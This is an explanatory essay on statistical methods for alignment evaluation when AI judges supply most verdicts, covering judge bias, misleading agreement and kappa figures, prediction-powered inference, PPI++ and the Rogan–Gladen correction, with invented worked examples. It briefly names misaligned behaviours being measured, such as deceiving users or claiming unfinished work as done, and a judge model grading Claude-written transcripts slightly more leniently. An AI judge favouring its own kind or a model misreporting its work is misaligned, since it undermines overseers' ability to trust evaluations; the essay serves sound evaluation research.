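# Statistically valid alignment evaluation when most judgments come from AI

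## Why raw judge scores mislead even when agreement is high

Alignment evaluation measures how often an AI model behaves in ways that its developers and users do not want, such as helping with a harmful request, deceiving the person it is talking to, or claiming to have finished work that it never did. Evaluators usually collect many of the model's answers, get a verdict on each, and report an average. A harmful-answer rate is the share of answers judged harmful, and a win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers now get most verdicts from a judge, an AI model that scores another model's answers. People check a small share of these verdicts, or just read some of the transcripts.

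A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, bases much of its alignment assessment on an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model. In each session, an AI investigator probes the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, from fraud to sycophancy. The judge was an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, which also served as an investigator. Anthropic reports average scores with 95% confidence intervals and concludes that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. Anthropic had made a similar claim when it released Opus 5 in July 2026, calling it "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit".

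Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts from a separate set of harmful-request tests and described patterns they saw, such as the model sometimes relaxing a limit it had already set. The company also lists blind spots in its audit, including very long sessions and languages other than English. It tests whether its models grade more leniently when told that Claude wrote the transcript, and Mythos 5.1 did so by about 0.1 points out of 10. These checks are useful, but the published number is the judge's average, and reading transcripts for patterns does not measure how far that average is from the one people would have given.

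### The terms, and an example

Suppose a laboratory wants to know what share of a new model's answers people would call harmful, and collects a random sample of 10,000 from the population of answers it cares about. Let Y = 1 if a human rater calls an answer harmful and Y = 0 otherwise, and let Ŷ be the judge's verdict on the same answer. The estimand, the quantity the laboratory wants to estimate, is the average of Y over the whole population. We call it the target rate, θ, and suppose its true value is 10%.

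The judge scores all 10,000 answers, and people label n = 400 of them. The other N = 9,600 answers, the judged pool, have only a judge score. The laboratory picks the 400 at random, so neither an answer's content nor its judge score affects whether a person labels it. This is random labelling, and statisticians call the missing labels "missing completely at random". For now, we treat the human labels as the truth, although raters disagree with one another and make mistakes.

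The simplest estimate ignores the judge and averages the 400 human labels. A different random 400 would give a slightly different average. The variance of the estimate is its average squared distance from its mean over such repeated draws. The standard error is the square root of the variance, which is roughly how far off a typical draw lands. For a share θ estimated from n labels, the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), here √(0.10 × 0.90/400), or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so a sample average of exactly 10% gives an interval of 7.1% to 12.9%.

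The 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. If the laboratory repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain θ. The share that actually do is the procedure's coverage. If coverage is only 60%, the intervals are mislabelled as 95% intervals.

Bias is the distance between θ and the average the estimate would have over all those repetitions. More data shrinks the standard error but not the bias, and the usual formula for the interval has no term for bias. So a biased estimate from a huge sample has a very narrow interval centered on the wrong value.

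### What the judge's average measures

Two rates describe the accuracy of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its sensitivity, q1, is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity, q0, is the share of harmless answers that it clears. Suppose the laboratory's judge has a respectable sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95.

An answer can end up with a flag in two ways. It is harmful and the judge catches it, which happens for a share θq1 of all answers, or it is harmless and the judge raises a false alarm, which happens for a share (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The judge's average therefore settles at

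p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

In the example this is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125. The judge reports a harmful rate of 12.5% for a model whose true rate is 10%. In whole answers:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| People call it harmless | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 800 + 8,550 = 9,350 answers, or 93.5%. That sounds like a good judge. (It is less impressive next to a program that clears everything without reading it, which would agree with people on 90% of these answers and report a harmful rate of zero.)

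Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this formula to show what the raw average estimates, and points out that it holds for win rates too, with "people prefer model A" in the place of "the answer is correct". Subtracting θ from p gives the judge bias:

judge bias = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1),

the false alarms minus the misses, here 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5 points. Fiedler adds that the raw average is right only if the judge is perfect. That is a little too strong, because the two kinds of error can cancel. This particular judge would be exactly right about a model with a true rate of 20%. But at a true rate of 2% it would report 6.5%, and at 40% it would report 35%. The laboratory would have to know the answer already in order to know whether it was at the lucky point.

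Judge scores cost little, so the laboratory may be tempted to simply have the judge score more answers. The next table shows what happens if it does. It gives the interval that someone would typically compute from the judge's verdicts alone, and how often such an interval would contain the true 10%.

| Answers scored by the judge | Typical "95%" interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.3% to 15.7% | about 70% |
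| 1,000 | 10.5% to 14.5% | about 33% |
| 10,000 | 11.9% to 13.1% | practically 0% |

As the judge scores more answers, the interval narrows around 12.5%, which is not the true rate. With only 400 verdicts, it is wide enough to include the true rate fairly often. A random sample of 144 human labels has a standard error of 2.5 points, the same size as the judge's bias. With more than 144 labels, the laboratory therefore gets a smaller typical error from the human labels alone than from the judge's raw average, no matter how many answers the judge scores. Yet according to Fiedler, publishing raw judge outputs without a correction or interval has become common practice.

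Real judges can be more accurate than this one. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether harmful examples in a model's prompt lead it to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with human labels on 320 answers, without telling the raters which experimental condition each answer came from. The judge's sensitivity was 0.851 and its specificity 0.989, which works out to flagging 40 of the 47 answers that people called misaligned and 3 of the other 273, for an overall agreement of about 97%. Even so, when the prompt demonstrated risky financial advice, people labeled 31.3% of answers misaligned and the judge labeled 27.5%. When the prompt demonstrated dangerous advice about sports, both labeled 26.3% misaligned. Using the judge's labels instead of the human ones therefore reduced the difference between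 the two conditions from five percentage points to about one.

This should not be overread, because each condition had only about 80 labelled answers and the whole discrepancy in the finance condition amounts to three of them. Judge errors of this size cannot account for the main finding of Liu and colleagues, a gap of about 30 points between two ways of presenting the same harmful text. But they could easily hide the gaps of one or two points that separate many successive models.

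### What agreement leaves open

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) work out how much bias is possible at a given rate of agreement. Agreement depends on the sum of the false alarms and the misses, while bias depends on their difference. In the example, the judge disagrees with people on 6.5% of answers (4.5% false alarms and 2.0% misses). With the same 93.5% agreement, the judge would report 16.5% if every disagreement were a false alarm and 3.5% if every one were a miss.

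An agreement rate of r generally allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction, though the limit can be lower when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If only 1% of answers are harmful, for example, a judge can't underestimate the harmful rate by more than 1 point. When comparing two models, the possible error doubles, because the judge could overrate one model by 1 − r and underrate the other by the same amount. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when the true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 13 points if agreement is 93.5% on both models.

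This standard is hard to meet for gaps of the size that developers discuss. On single-turn harmful requests without a system prompt, Anthropic reports harmless-response rates of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for Opus 5. To settle that 1.67-point gap by agreement alone, a grader would have to match people on more than 99.1% of answers for each model. Anthropic describes the grading of this test as deliberately conservative, and the grader flagged many responses for their procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use. How much of the gap is real depends on whether people would call those responses harmful. Under such a rule, a model that writes more of them than its predecessor will look worse even if people would not mind them.

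This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that real judges make all their errors in one direction for one model and in the opposite direction for the next. Some bias doesn't affect rankings. If the judge is better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, p rises whenever θ rises, so the ranking stays the same and only the gaps shrink, in the example to three quarters of their true size. Anthropic says its audit scores are valuable primarily for comparing models, because the absolute values depend so much on the mix of scenarios. That is sensible advice about the scenarios, but judge error can still distort the comparison unless the judge makes the same kinds of error on every model.

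Dorner and colleagues describe a case where the judge's errors affect models so differently that the ranking is exactly reversed. Suppose an exam has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the judge's own answers serve as the key. Every model under test gets right all the questions the judge gets right, plus some others. The judge is right on 80 questions, model A on 85 and model B on 95. Both models earn full marks on the 80 questions the judge gets right. On the other 20, the key is wrong, so a model loses marks for correct answers and gains them for making the same mistakes as the judge. Model A gets 5 of those 20 right and 15 wrong, so it scores 95%. Model B gets 15 right and 5 wrong, so it scores 85%. Among models like these, a more accurate model always scores lower.

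The researchers illustrate this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. In one illustration GPT-4, which gets 84% of the questions right, supplied the key for grading Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious models, which the researchers made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers. In another, Llama-3-70B, at 79%, graded the ten models that led a public MMLU ranking in July 2024. Real models are not strictly better than one another on every question, so the second ranking did not reverse completely, but it came out badly scrambled. These are old models by now. The argument does not depend on their age, only on the judge being weaker than what it grades, which is the normal situation when a developer tests a new model with the previous one. (Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number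 of human labels needed, even after correction.)

The proof of the reversal concerns questions with right answers, so it may not carry over fully to alignment. A judge of harmfulness doesn't need to be able to write a subtle deception to notice one. Still, some deceptions will be too subtle for it, and if a stronger model produces more of those, the judge will be less sensitive on that model's outputs, where sensitivity matters. The reversal plausibly carries over to some degree, but the MMLU results don't show how much.

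### False findings at high agreement

Researchers usually defend their use of AI judges by reporting inter-rater reliability, which measures how well the judge's scores match human scores on a small sample. For yes-or-no verdicts, the standard measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. In the running example, the observed agreement is 93.5% and the agreement expected by chance is 80%, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or about 0.68. By a widely used convention, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The judge that Liu and colleagues used reached 0.871.

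Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this defence with simulations. They measured how often a standard significance test on the judge's raw scores finds a significant difference between groups of answers that people would score the same on average. Such a result is a false positive, and a sound test at the usual threshold produces one 5% of the time.

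How much raw scores mislead depends on what is wrong with the simulated judge. Arawjo gave the judges a systematic bias of 0.03, 0.07 or 0.30 standard deviations of the human scores. The largest of these is about a third of a point on a five-point rating scale. The bias was either the same for every group, in which case it cancels when groups are compared, or it favoured one group over another. Arawjo also added random noise, ranging from almost none to enough to make the scores nearly worthless. Some simulated judges also avoided or overused the ends of the scale, or rewarded an irrelevant feature such as length.

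On Likert data, for most measures of reliability, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate rose steadily with the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. On yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa did go with a lower rate, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Simulated judges with noise but no bias stayed at 5% throughout, so the excess comes from bias.

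When a judge favors one model, the risk of a false positive rises with the judge's agreement with people, because there is less random noise to hide the bias. Take two models whose answers people would rate the same on average, 200 answers from each, and a judge that overrates one model by 0.3 standard deviations. If the judge makes no other errors, a standard test will declare a difference about 85% of the time. Adding random noise with the same standard deviation as the human ratings lowers the judge's correlation with people to about 0.71 and the false-positive rate to about 56%. With noise of three times that standard deviation, the correlation is about 0.32 and the false-positive rate about 16%. The test cannot distinguish the judge's preference from a real difference between the models. The bias also barely affects the correlation, which mostly reflects the spread between good and bad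 answers, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations is small compared with that spread.

On Likert data the peak comes somewhat before perfect agreement because the scores are whole points. If a judge's only fault is a shift of less than half a point, its scores round back to the right ones unless a little noise pushes some of them past the rounding threshold. Arawjo found the peak at 0.92 to 0.95 on a seven-point scale, where half a point is a smaller part of the spread.

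The simulated rates depend on the biases that Arawjo chose to put in, and a judge with the same small bias towards every model would be harmless in comparisons. Arawjo also ran the tests on real judge scores, where the average false-positive rate without correction ranged from 57% to 97% depending on the test. But that check was deliberately harsh because each group got its scores from a different judge model, which few evaluators would do on purpose.

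Arawjo's demonstration with student essays is closer to ordinary practice. It uses 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English, all already scored by trained raters. The average human scores for the four topics range only from 3.06 to 3.15 on a five-point scale, and the differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.47, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large 47% of the time). Six judge models from different providers then scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averaged judge scores agreed with the raters' scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66, a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements than small ones. This counts as "substantial agreement", and many papers would include no further check on the judges.

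The same test on the raw judge scores gave p = 0.00019, and three of the six pairs of topics appeared to differ. This happened because the judges had made small errors, overrating essays on "Being busy" by 0.15 points and underrating those on "Distance learning" by 0.06. Checking agreement on a different random 30 essays per topic would not have revealed these errors, since the median kappa across 300 such draws was 0.63. But the 120 human scores contained more information than the kappa calculated from them. When Arawjo used them to correct the judges' scores instead of only to measure agreement, the test no longer found a difference (p = 0.31).

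## Correcting judge scores with a small human sample

In the running example, the average of the 400 human labels is unbiased, with a standard error of 1.50 points. The judge's average over the other 9,600 answers has a standard error of only 0.34 points, but it is 2.5 points too high. The laboratory can combine the two into an unbiased estimate that is more precise than the human labels alone, without knowing the judge's bias beforehand.

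### Control variates

Suppose people call 44 of the 400 labelled answers harmful, or 11.0%. The human labels alone don't show whether this sample is typical, but the judge's verdicts provide some evidence. The judge flags 56 of the same 400 answers, or 14.0%, and 1,200 of the 9,600 in the pool, or 12.5%. Because the laboratory picked the 400 at random, these percentages differ only by chance, and the sample contains too many flagged answers. Flagged answers are harmful much more often than cleared ones, so the sample probably contains too many harmful answers as well, and the laboratory should lower its estimate of 11.0% somewhat. This reasoning works even if the judge is far too strict, as long as it flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones.

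Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. They start from a noisy average Ȳ of n measurements and take the average C̄ of a second quantity over the same n cases. If they know the true mean μ of the second quantity, they can replace Ȳ with

Ȳ − λ(C̄ − μ),

where λ is a weight of their choice. Over repeated samples the bracket averages zero, so subtracting a fixed multiple of it adds no bias. If C̄ tends to be too high when Ȳ is too high, the subtraction also removes part of the error. How much it removes depends on the covariance Cov(Y, C), the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. The variance of the adjusted average is

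[Var(Y) − 2λCov(Y, C) + λ²Var(C)]/n.

The variance is smallest when the weight λ is Cov(Y, C)/Var(C), the slope of the line that best predicts Y from C. The variance is then (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between Y and C, so a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance.

### The judge's average plus its measured error

The laboratory could also start from the judge's average and correct it by the error it observes on the labelled sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach its current name, PPI for short. The PPI estimate of the target rate is

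(average of Ŷ over the judged pool) + (average of Y − Ŷ over the labelled sample).

In the sample above, this is 12.5% + (11.0% − 14.0%) = 9.5%.

To see why PPI is unbiased, let p again be the rate at which the judge flags answers in the whole population. The pool average of Ŷ has mean p, the labelled average of Y has mean θ, and the labelled average of Ŷ has mean p, so the estimate has mean p + θ − p = θ. Because p cancels, the estimate centers on the target rate even if the judge is harsh, lenient or completely random. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the same argument for opinion polls, with AI predictions of respondents' answers in place of judge scores.

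The precision of the estimate does depend on the judge. No answer is in both the pool and the labelled sample, so the two averages are independent and their variances add up:

Var(PPI) = Var(Y − Ŷ)/n + Var(Ŷ)/N.

For yes-or-no verdicts, Y − Ŷ is 1 when the judge misses a harmful answer, −1 when it raises a false alarm, and 0 when it agrees with people. Its mean square is therefore the disagreement rate, and its variance is the disagreement rate minus the squared judge bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive this variance in terms of sensitivity and specificity in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In the example, the variance is 0.065 − 0.025² = 0.0644, and dividing by 400 gives 0.000161.

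Agreement between judge and human scores matters because it largely determines the variance of the prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimate. It does not reveal the bias of a raw judge average. For example, a judge that rated every answer exactly one point too high on a ten-point scale would be badly biased, but PPI would remove the error completely without any loss of precision.

The second term is the noise in the pool average. In the example it is 0.125 × 0.875/9,600, or 0.000011. Adding the two terms and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.31 points, compared with 1.50 for the human labels alone. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which applies PPI to ranked lists of results, points out that each extra judged example lowers the variance without adding bias. In the example, though, the pool contributes only 7%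 of the variance, so even an infinite pool would lower the standard error to just 1.27 points.

### Choosing how much weight the judge gets

PPI can also do harm. Its first term contains

Var(Y − Ŷ) = Var(Y) + Var(Ŷ) − 2Cov(Y, Ŷ),

so the judge's scores bring in their own variance, and only the covariance makes up for it. If the judge flipped a coin for every answer, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would rise from 1.50 to 2.96 points. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the laboratory would have been much better off ignoring the judge.

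Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge's scores an adjustable weight λ:

(average of Y over the labelled sample) + λ × (average of Ŷ over the pool − average of Ŷ over the labelled sample).

With λ = 0 this is the average of the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the bracket averages zero. To find the best λ, collect everything that comes from the labelled sample into an average of Y − λŶ and add the variance of the pool part:

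V(λ) = [Var(Y) − 2λCov(Y, Ŷ) + λ²Var(Ŷ)]/n + λ²Var(Ŷ)/N.

This is a parabola in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives

λ* = Cov(Y, Ŷ)/[(1 + n/N)Var(Ŷ)],

and putting this back into V gives the smallest variance,

V(λ*) = [Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)].

ρ is the correlation between judge verdicts and human labels. The estimate's variance is a parabola in λ, symmetric around its minimum at λ*, so plain PPI (λ = 1) has lower variance than the human labels alone (λ = 0) exactly when λ* is above one half. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for a large pool as Var(Ŷ) < 2Cov(Y, Ŷ).

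In the example, 8% of answers are both harmful and flagged, so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.10 × 0.125 = 0.0675. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.1094 and 1 + n/N is 1.042, which makes λ* about 0.59. The squared correlation is 0.46, so the smallest variance is 0.000125 and the standard error is 1.12 percentage points. Without a judge, the laboratory would need about 720 human labels instead of 400 for the same precision.

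The judge has 93.5% agreement but gets a weight of only 0.59 because people judge only 64% of its flagged answers to be harmful (800 of 1,250), along with 2.3% of its cleared answers (200 of 8,750). If the labelled sample contains one extra flagged answer in place of a cleared one, it contains on average 0.64 − 0.023, or about 0.62, extra harmful answers. Plain PPI subtracts 1, which is too much. The factor 1 + n/N then lowers the weight from 0.62 to 0.59 because the pool average is noisy too.

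The next table gives standard errors in percentage points for different judges, assuming 400 labelled answers, 9,600 in the pool and a target rate of 10%.

| Judge | Agreement | Human labels only | Plain PPI | PPI++ | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.99 | 98.6% | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.95 | 93.5% | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.12 | 0.59 |
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90 | 89.0% | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.43 |
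| Coin flip | 50.0% | 1.50 | 2.96 | 1.50 | 0 |

Many evaluators would accept the 89% agreement of the judge in the third row. Yet plain PPI with this judge gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, while PPI++ gives a clearly more precise one.

PPI++ is the control variate formula from above, with the judge's verdict as the second quantity and the pool average in place of the known mean μ. Song and colleagues write it this way, and *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) also calls PPI's variance reduction a direct instance of the control variate principle. The only difference from the textbook version is that the laboratory has to estimate μ, and the factor 1 + n/N accounts for the variance this adds. The factor approaches 1 as the pool grows. With no pool at all, the best weight is zero, because the laboratory can't tell from judge scores on the labelled answers alone whether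 that sample is unusual.

Some versions of PPI average the judge's scores over all 10,000 answers instead of only the 9,600 without a human label. This is the same as setting λ to 0.96 in the formula above, and it lowers the standard error of plain PPI from 1.31 to 1.28 points. Once the laboratory tunes λ, the two versions are practically equivalent.

### Estimating the weight from the same labels

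The laboratory doesn't know the covariance, so it estimates λ* from the labelled sample. The free Python package ppi_py does this by default. Suppose the judge flagged 35 of the 44 answers that people called harmful and 21 of the other 356. The estimate of λ* is then 0.63, and PPI++ gives 11.0% + 0.63 × (12.5% − 14.0%), or 10.1%. The laboratory calculates the 95% intervals by putting the variances it observed into the formulas.

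| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 11.0% | 7.9% to 14.1% |
| Plain PPI | 9.5% | 6.8% to 12.2% |
| PPI++ | 10.1% | 7.7% to 12.4% |

This is one invented sample, and in some others the human average would be closer to 10% than the PPI++ estimate. Over many samples, the PPI++ estimate is closer more often, and its interval is about a quarter narrower.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested the tuning on simulated data, where the predictions were the true values plus random noise. PPI++ performed like plain PPI when the noise was low, like the human labels alone when it was high, and better than both in between. This follows from the formulas above. For example, if the noise has the same variance as the true values and the pool is large, plain PPI and the labels alone are equally precise, and a weight of one half makes the interval 29% narrower than either.

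The PPI++ abstract says that the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, object that this holds only as the number of labels grows without limit, whereas people need a judge most when they have few labels. A small sample gives a poor estimate of the weight λ*, and a bad weight adds variance. For normally distributed data and an unlimited pool, Mani and colleagues prove that the correlation between judge and human scores must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for PPI++ to beat n human labels alone. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.05 for 400. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.68, well above both, though the exact threshold is different for yes-or-no labels.

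Using the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate also introduces a slight bias and tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues study cross-fitting as a remedy. The laboratory splits the labelled sample into two halves, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. This removes the bias, but each λ is estimated from half as many labels, which raises the required correlation for 20 labels from 0.24 to 0.35. Either version is adequate with 400 labels and a decent judge, but with 20 labels the laboratory needs some prior reason to believe that the judge is good, because so few labels can hardly establish it.

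### From word overlap to AI judges

None of this mathematics is new. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that plain PPI is the same formula as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976, and that PPI++ corresponds to their generalized regression estimator. For example, a survey statistician might know the age and income of everyone in a country, predict from these how each person would answer a question, and correct the average prediction with a small sample of real answers. Mozer complains that the PPI literature does not fully acknowledge this earlier work, although the original PPI paper names the difference estimator as its formula for averages.

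Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, brought control variates to the evaluation of language systems. There were no usable AI judges yet, so they used automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts how many words a text shares with a reference answer. They collected 10,000 human judgments of machine-written news summaries and of answers to questions, and measured data efficiency, the number of human judgments that the plain average needs divided by the number that the corrected average needs. In theory it equals

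(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average verdict of infinitely many raters, and γ is the variance from disagreement among raters divided by the variance of those average verdicts.

The gains were small. Reported data efficiencies were 1.08 to 1.15, a saving of 7% to 13% of the human judgments, and individual examples in the charts ranged from 1.03 to 1.16. One cause was ROUGE, whose correlation with human judgments was only 0.31 for one question-answering system, largely because it gave low scores to many correct answers that used unexpected words. The other cause was disagreement among raters. When they scored the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.00, so their disagreement accounted for half of the variance in the labels. Asking people to correct the summaries and counting their edits lowered γ to 0.36, but it raised the price from about 15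 to 40 cents per summary and changed what the evaluation measured.

Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator using the same labels and metric has a smaller worst-case variance than theirs with the best weight. The disappointing savings were therefore due to the metric and the raters, and better statistical methods would not have increased them.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the correction beyond averages. Suppose the laboratory wants to estimate the median harm score on a continuous scale. For any value t, the share of answers that people would score at or below t is an average of yes-or-no quantities, so PPI can estimate it. The laboratory takes the share of judge scores in the pool that are at or below t, then adds the human share minus the judge share on the labelled sample. It repeats this for many values of t, and the values for which the corrected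 share is compatible with 50% form the confidence interval for the median. Regression coefficients work similarly, because they solve an equation that sets some average to zero, and PPI can correct that average.

"Prediction-Powered Inference" tested the method on scientific datasets for which all the true labels were known. Each of 100 trials used the labels of a random subset and hid the rest. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, PPI needed 189 labelled images and the standard method needed 449. To show that certain chemical modifications are more common in the disordered regions of proteins, PPI needed 316 labels and the standard method 799. Other gains were smaller, such as 764 labels instead of 900 in a study of gene expression. In every application, the confidence interval calculated by treating the predictions as true labels missed the right value.

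*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) then applied PPI++ to evaluating AI models, including on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. It also extended the method to judges that give a probability for each possible verdict instead of choosing one.

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) measures most directly how much human labelling a judge saves in such comparisons. Its method, Control Variates Evaluation, estimates the win rate of one model over another. A judge scores every pair of answers in the evaluation set, and people label a random subset with 1 if they prefer the first model's answer, 0 if they prefer the second's, and 0.5 for a tie. The method then estimates λ from the labelled pairs and applies essentially the PPI++ formula.

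Zhou and colleagues used existing human verdicts, about 33,000 from Chatbot Arena and 3,360 from MT-Bench, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 verdicts. The judges were GPT-4 and small reward models with 2 or 8 billion parameters. Developers train reward models to predict how much people will like an answer. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the reward models on human verdicts, training a separate judge for each model under test on comparisons between the other models only. The table shows the average saving in human labels at equal precision.

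| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

These figures are squared correlations between judge and human verdicts, which the theory predicts will equal the saving. To check this, Zhou and colleagues redrew the labelled subset 1,000 times for each pair of models and measured the actual errors. The error of the corrected estimate fell almost exactly as fast as the formula predicted. A laboratory can therefore estimate what a judge will save before paying for the full evaluation, by labelling a small pilot sample and computing the squared correlation. The prediction assumes a pool much larger than the labelled sample. In the running example, the squared correlation predicts a saving of 46%, and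 the saving with the pool of 9,600 is 44%.

A 12% saving in labels corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35, half that of the judge in the running example. GPT-4 is an old model and today's judges may well do better, but people often disagree about which of two decent answers they prefer, which limits how well any judge can correlate with them. GPT-4's uncorrected average was far off on these data, so the correction was worth making even where it saved few labels.

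Zhou and colleagues also used the small reward models as judges and GPT-4's verdicts in place of human labels, and needed 13% to 23% fewer GPT-4 verdicts. This is a sensible way to cut computing costs, but the corrected estimate then targets GPT-4's average, including whatever bias GPT-4 has.

### What the proof requires

The proof relies on how the laboratory collected its data, but not on the judge's accuracy or any theory of why the judge makes mistakes.

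The laboratory must choose the labelled answers at random. Many teams instead have people review the answers that the judge flagged, since most of the harmful ones are there. Suppose the laboratory did this and applied plain PPI to 400 flagged answers. People would call about 64% of them harmful and the judge 100%, so the correction would be −36 points and the estimated harmful rate would be 12.5% − 36%, or −23.5%. In this case the absurd result would give the mistake away, but a milder preference for suspicious answers would produce a wrong number that looks normal. (Labelling some kinds of answers more often than others is fine if the laboratory controls the probabilities and weights the labels accordingly.)

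The labelled sample and the pool must also both come from the population whose rate the laboratory wants to know. Mozer describes a tempting way to break this rule when comparing two groups, which is to compute a single correction from the labels of both. Suppose the judge overstates the harmful rate of an old model by 2.5 points and that of a new one by 0.5 points. A pooled correction from equal numbers of labels subtracts 1.5 points from both, so the difference between the models is still wrong by 2 points, however many labels are collected. Each model needs its own labelled sample, which is expensive. With 400 labels for each of two models like those in the example, and separate random samples, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 1.6 points even with PPI++, which is too large to confirm the gaps of one or two points that developers report between successive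 models.

Finally, the laboratory must finalize the judge before looking at the labels used for the correction. Developers commonly rewrite a judge's instructions until its verdicts match a set of human labels. If they reuse those labels for the correction, the judge will make fewer errors on the labelled answers than on the pool, so the correction will be too small. In the extreme case, a judge that had memorized the 400 labels would show no errors on them. If it still made its usual errors on the pool, plain PPI would give 12.5% with an interval of about 11.8% to 13.2%. This is the raw judge average, but it would appear to have been corrected. Song and colleagues call this mistake double-dipping. Using house prices predicted from satellite images, they show that it makes the intervals too narrow and lowers their coverage. Developers can avoid it by keeping one set of labels for improving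 the judge and another for correcting it.

Song and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from the data whether these conditions hold. But an evaluator who runs the study can ensure that they do by freezing the judge, using a random number generator to choose which answers in the pool to label, and getting a human label for every answer chosen.

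## Correcting with the judge's error rates

PPI corrects the judge's average error without separating false alarms from misses. An older method, from disease screening, estimates the two error rates separately and uses them to estimate the true rate from the judge's verdicts. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the correction.

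The method starts from the formula for the judge's average, p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q0) + θ(q0 + q1 − 1), and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The judge in the running example would flag 5% of answers from a model that was never harmful and 80% from one that was always harmful, and J is the difference, 0.75. The judge actually flags 12.5%, which is a tenth of the way from 5% to 80%, so the harmful rate is 10%. A judge that flips a coin has a J of zero because it flags half of any model's answers, so its average contains no information about θ.

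The laboratory has to estimate the judge's error rates from its labelled sample. In that sample, the judge flagged 35 of the 44 answers that people called harmful and 21 of the other 356. That gives a sensitivity of 0.795, a specificity of 0.941 and a J of 0.736. The judge flagged 12.5% of the pool, so the corrected estimate is (0.125 − 0.059)/0.736, or 9.0%.

### What dividing by J costs

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance. If n1 and n0 are the numbers of labelled answers that people call harmful and harmless, it is

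[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/n0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/n1]/J².

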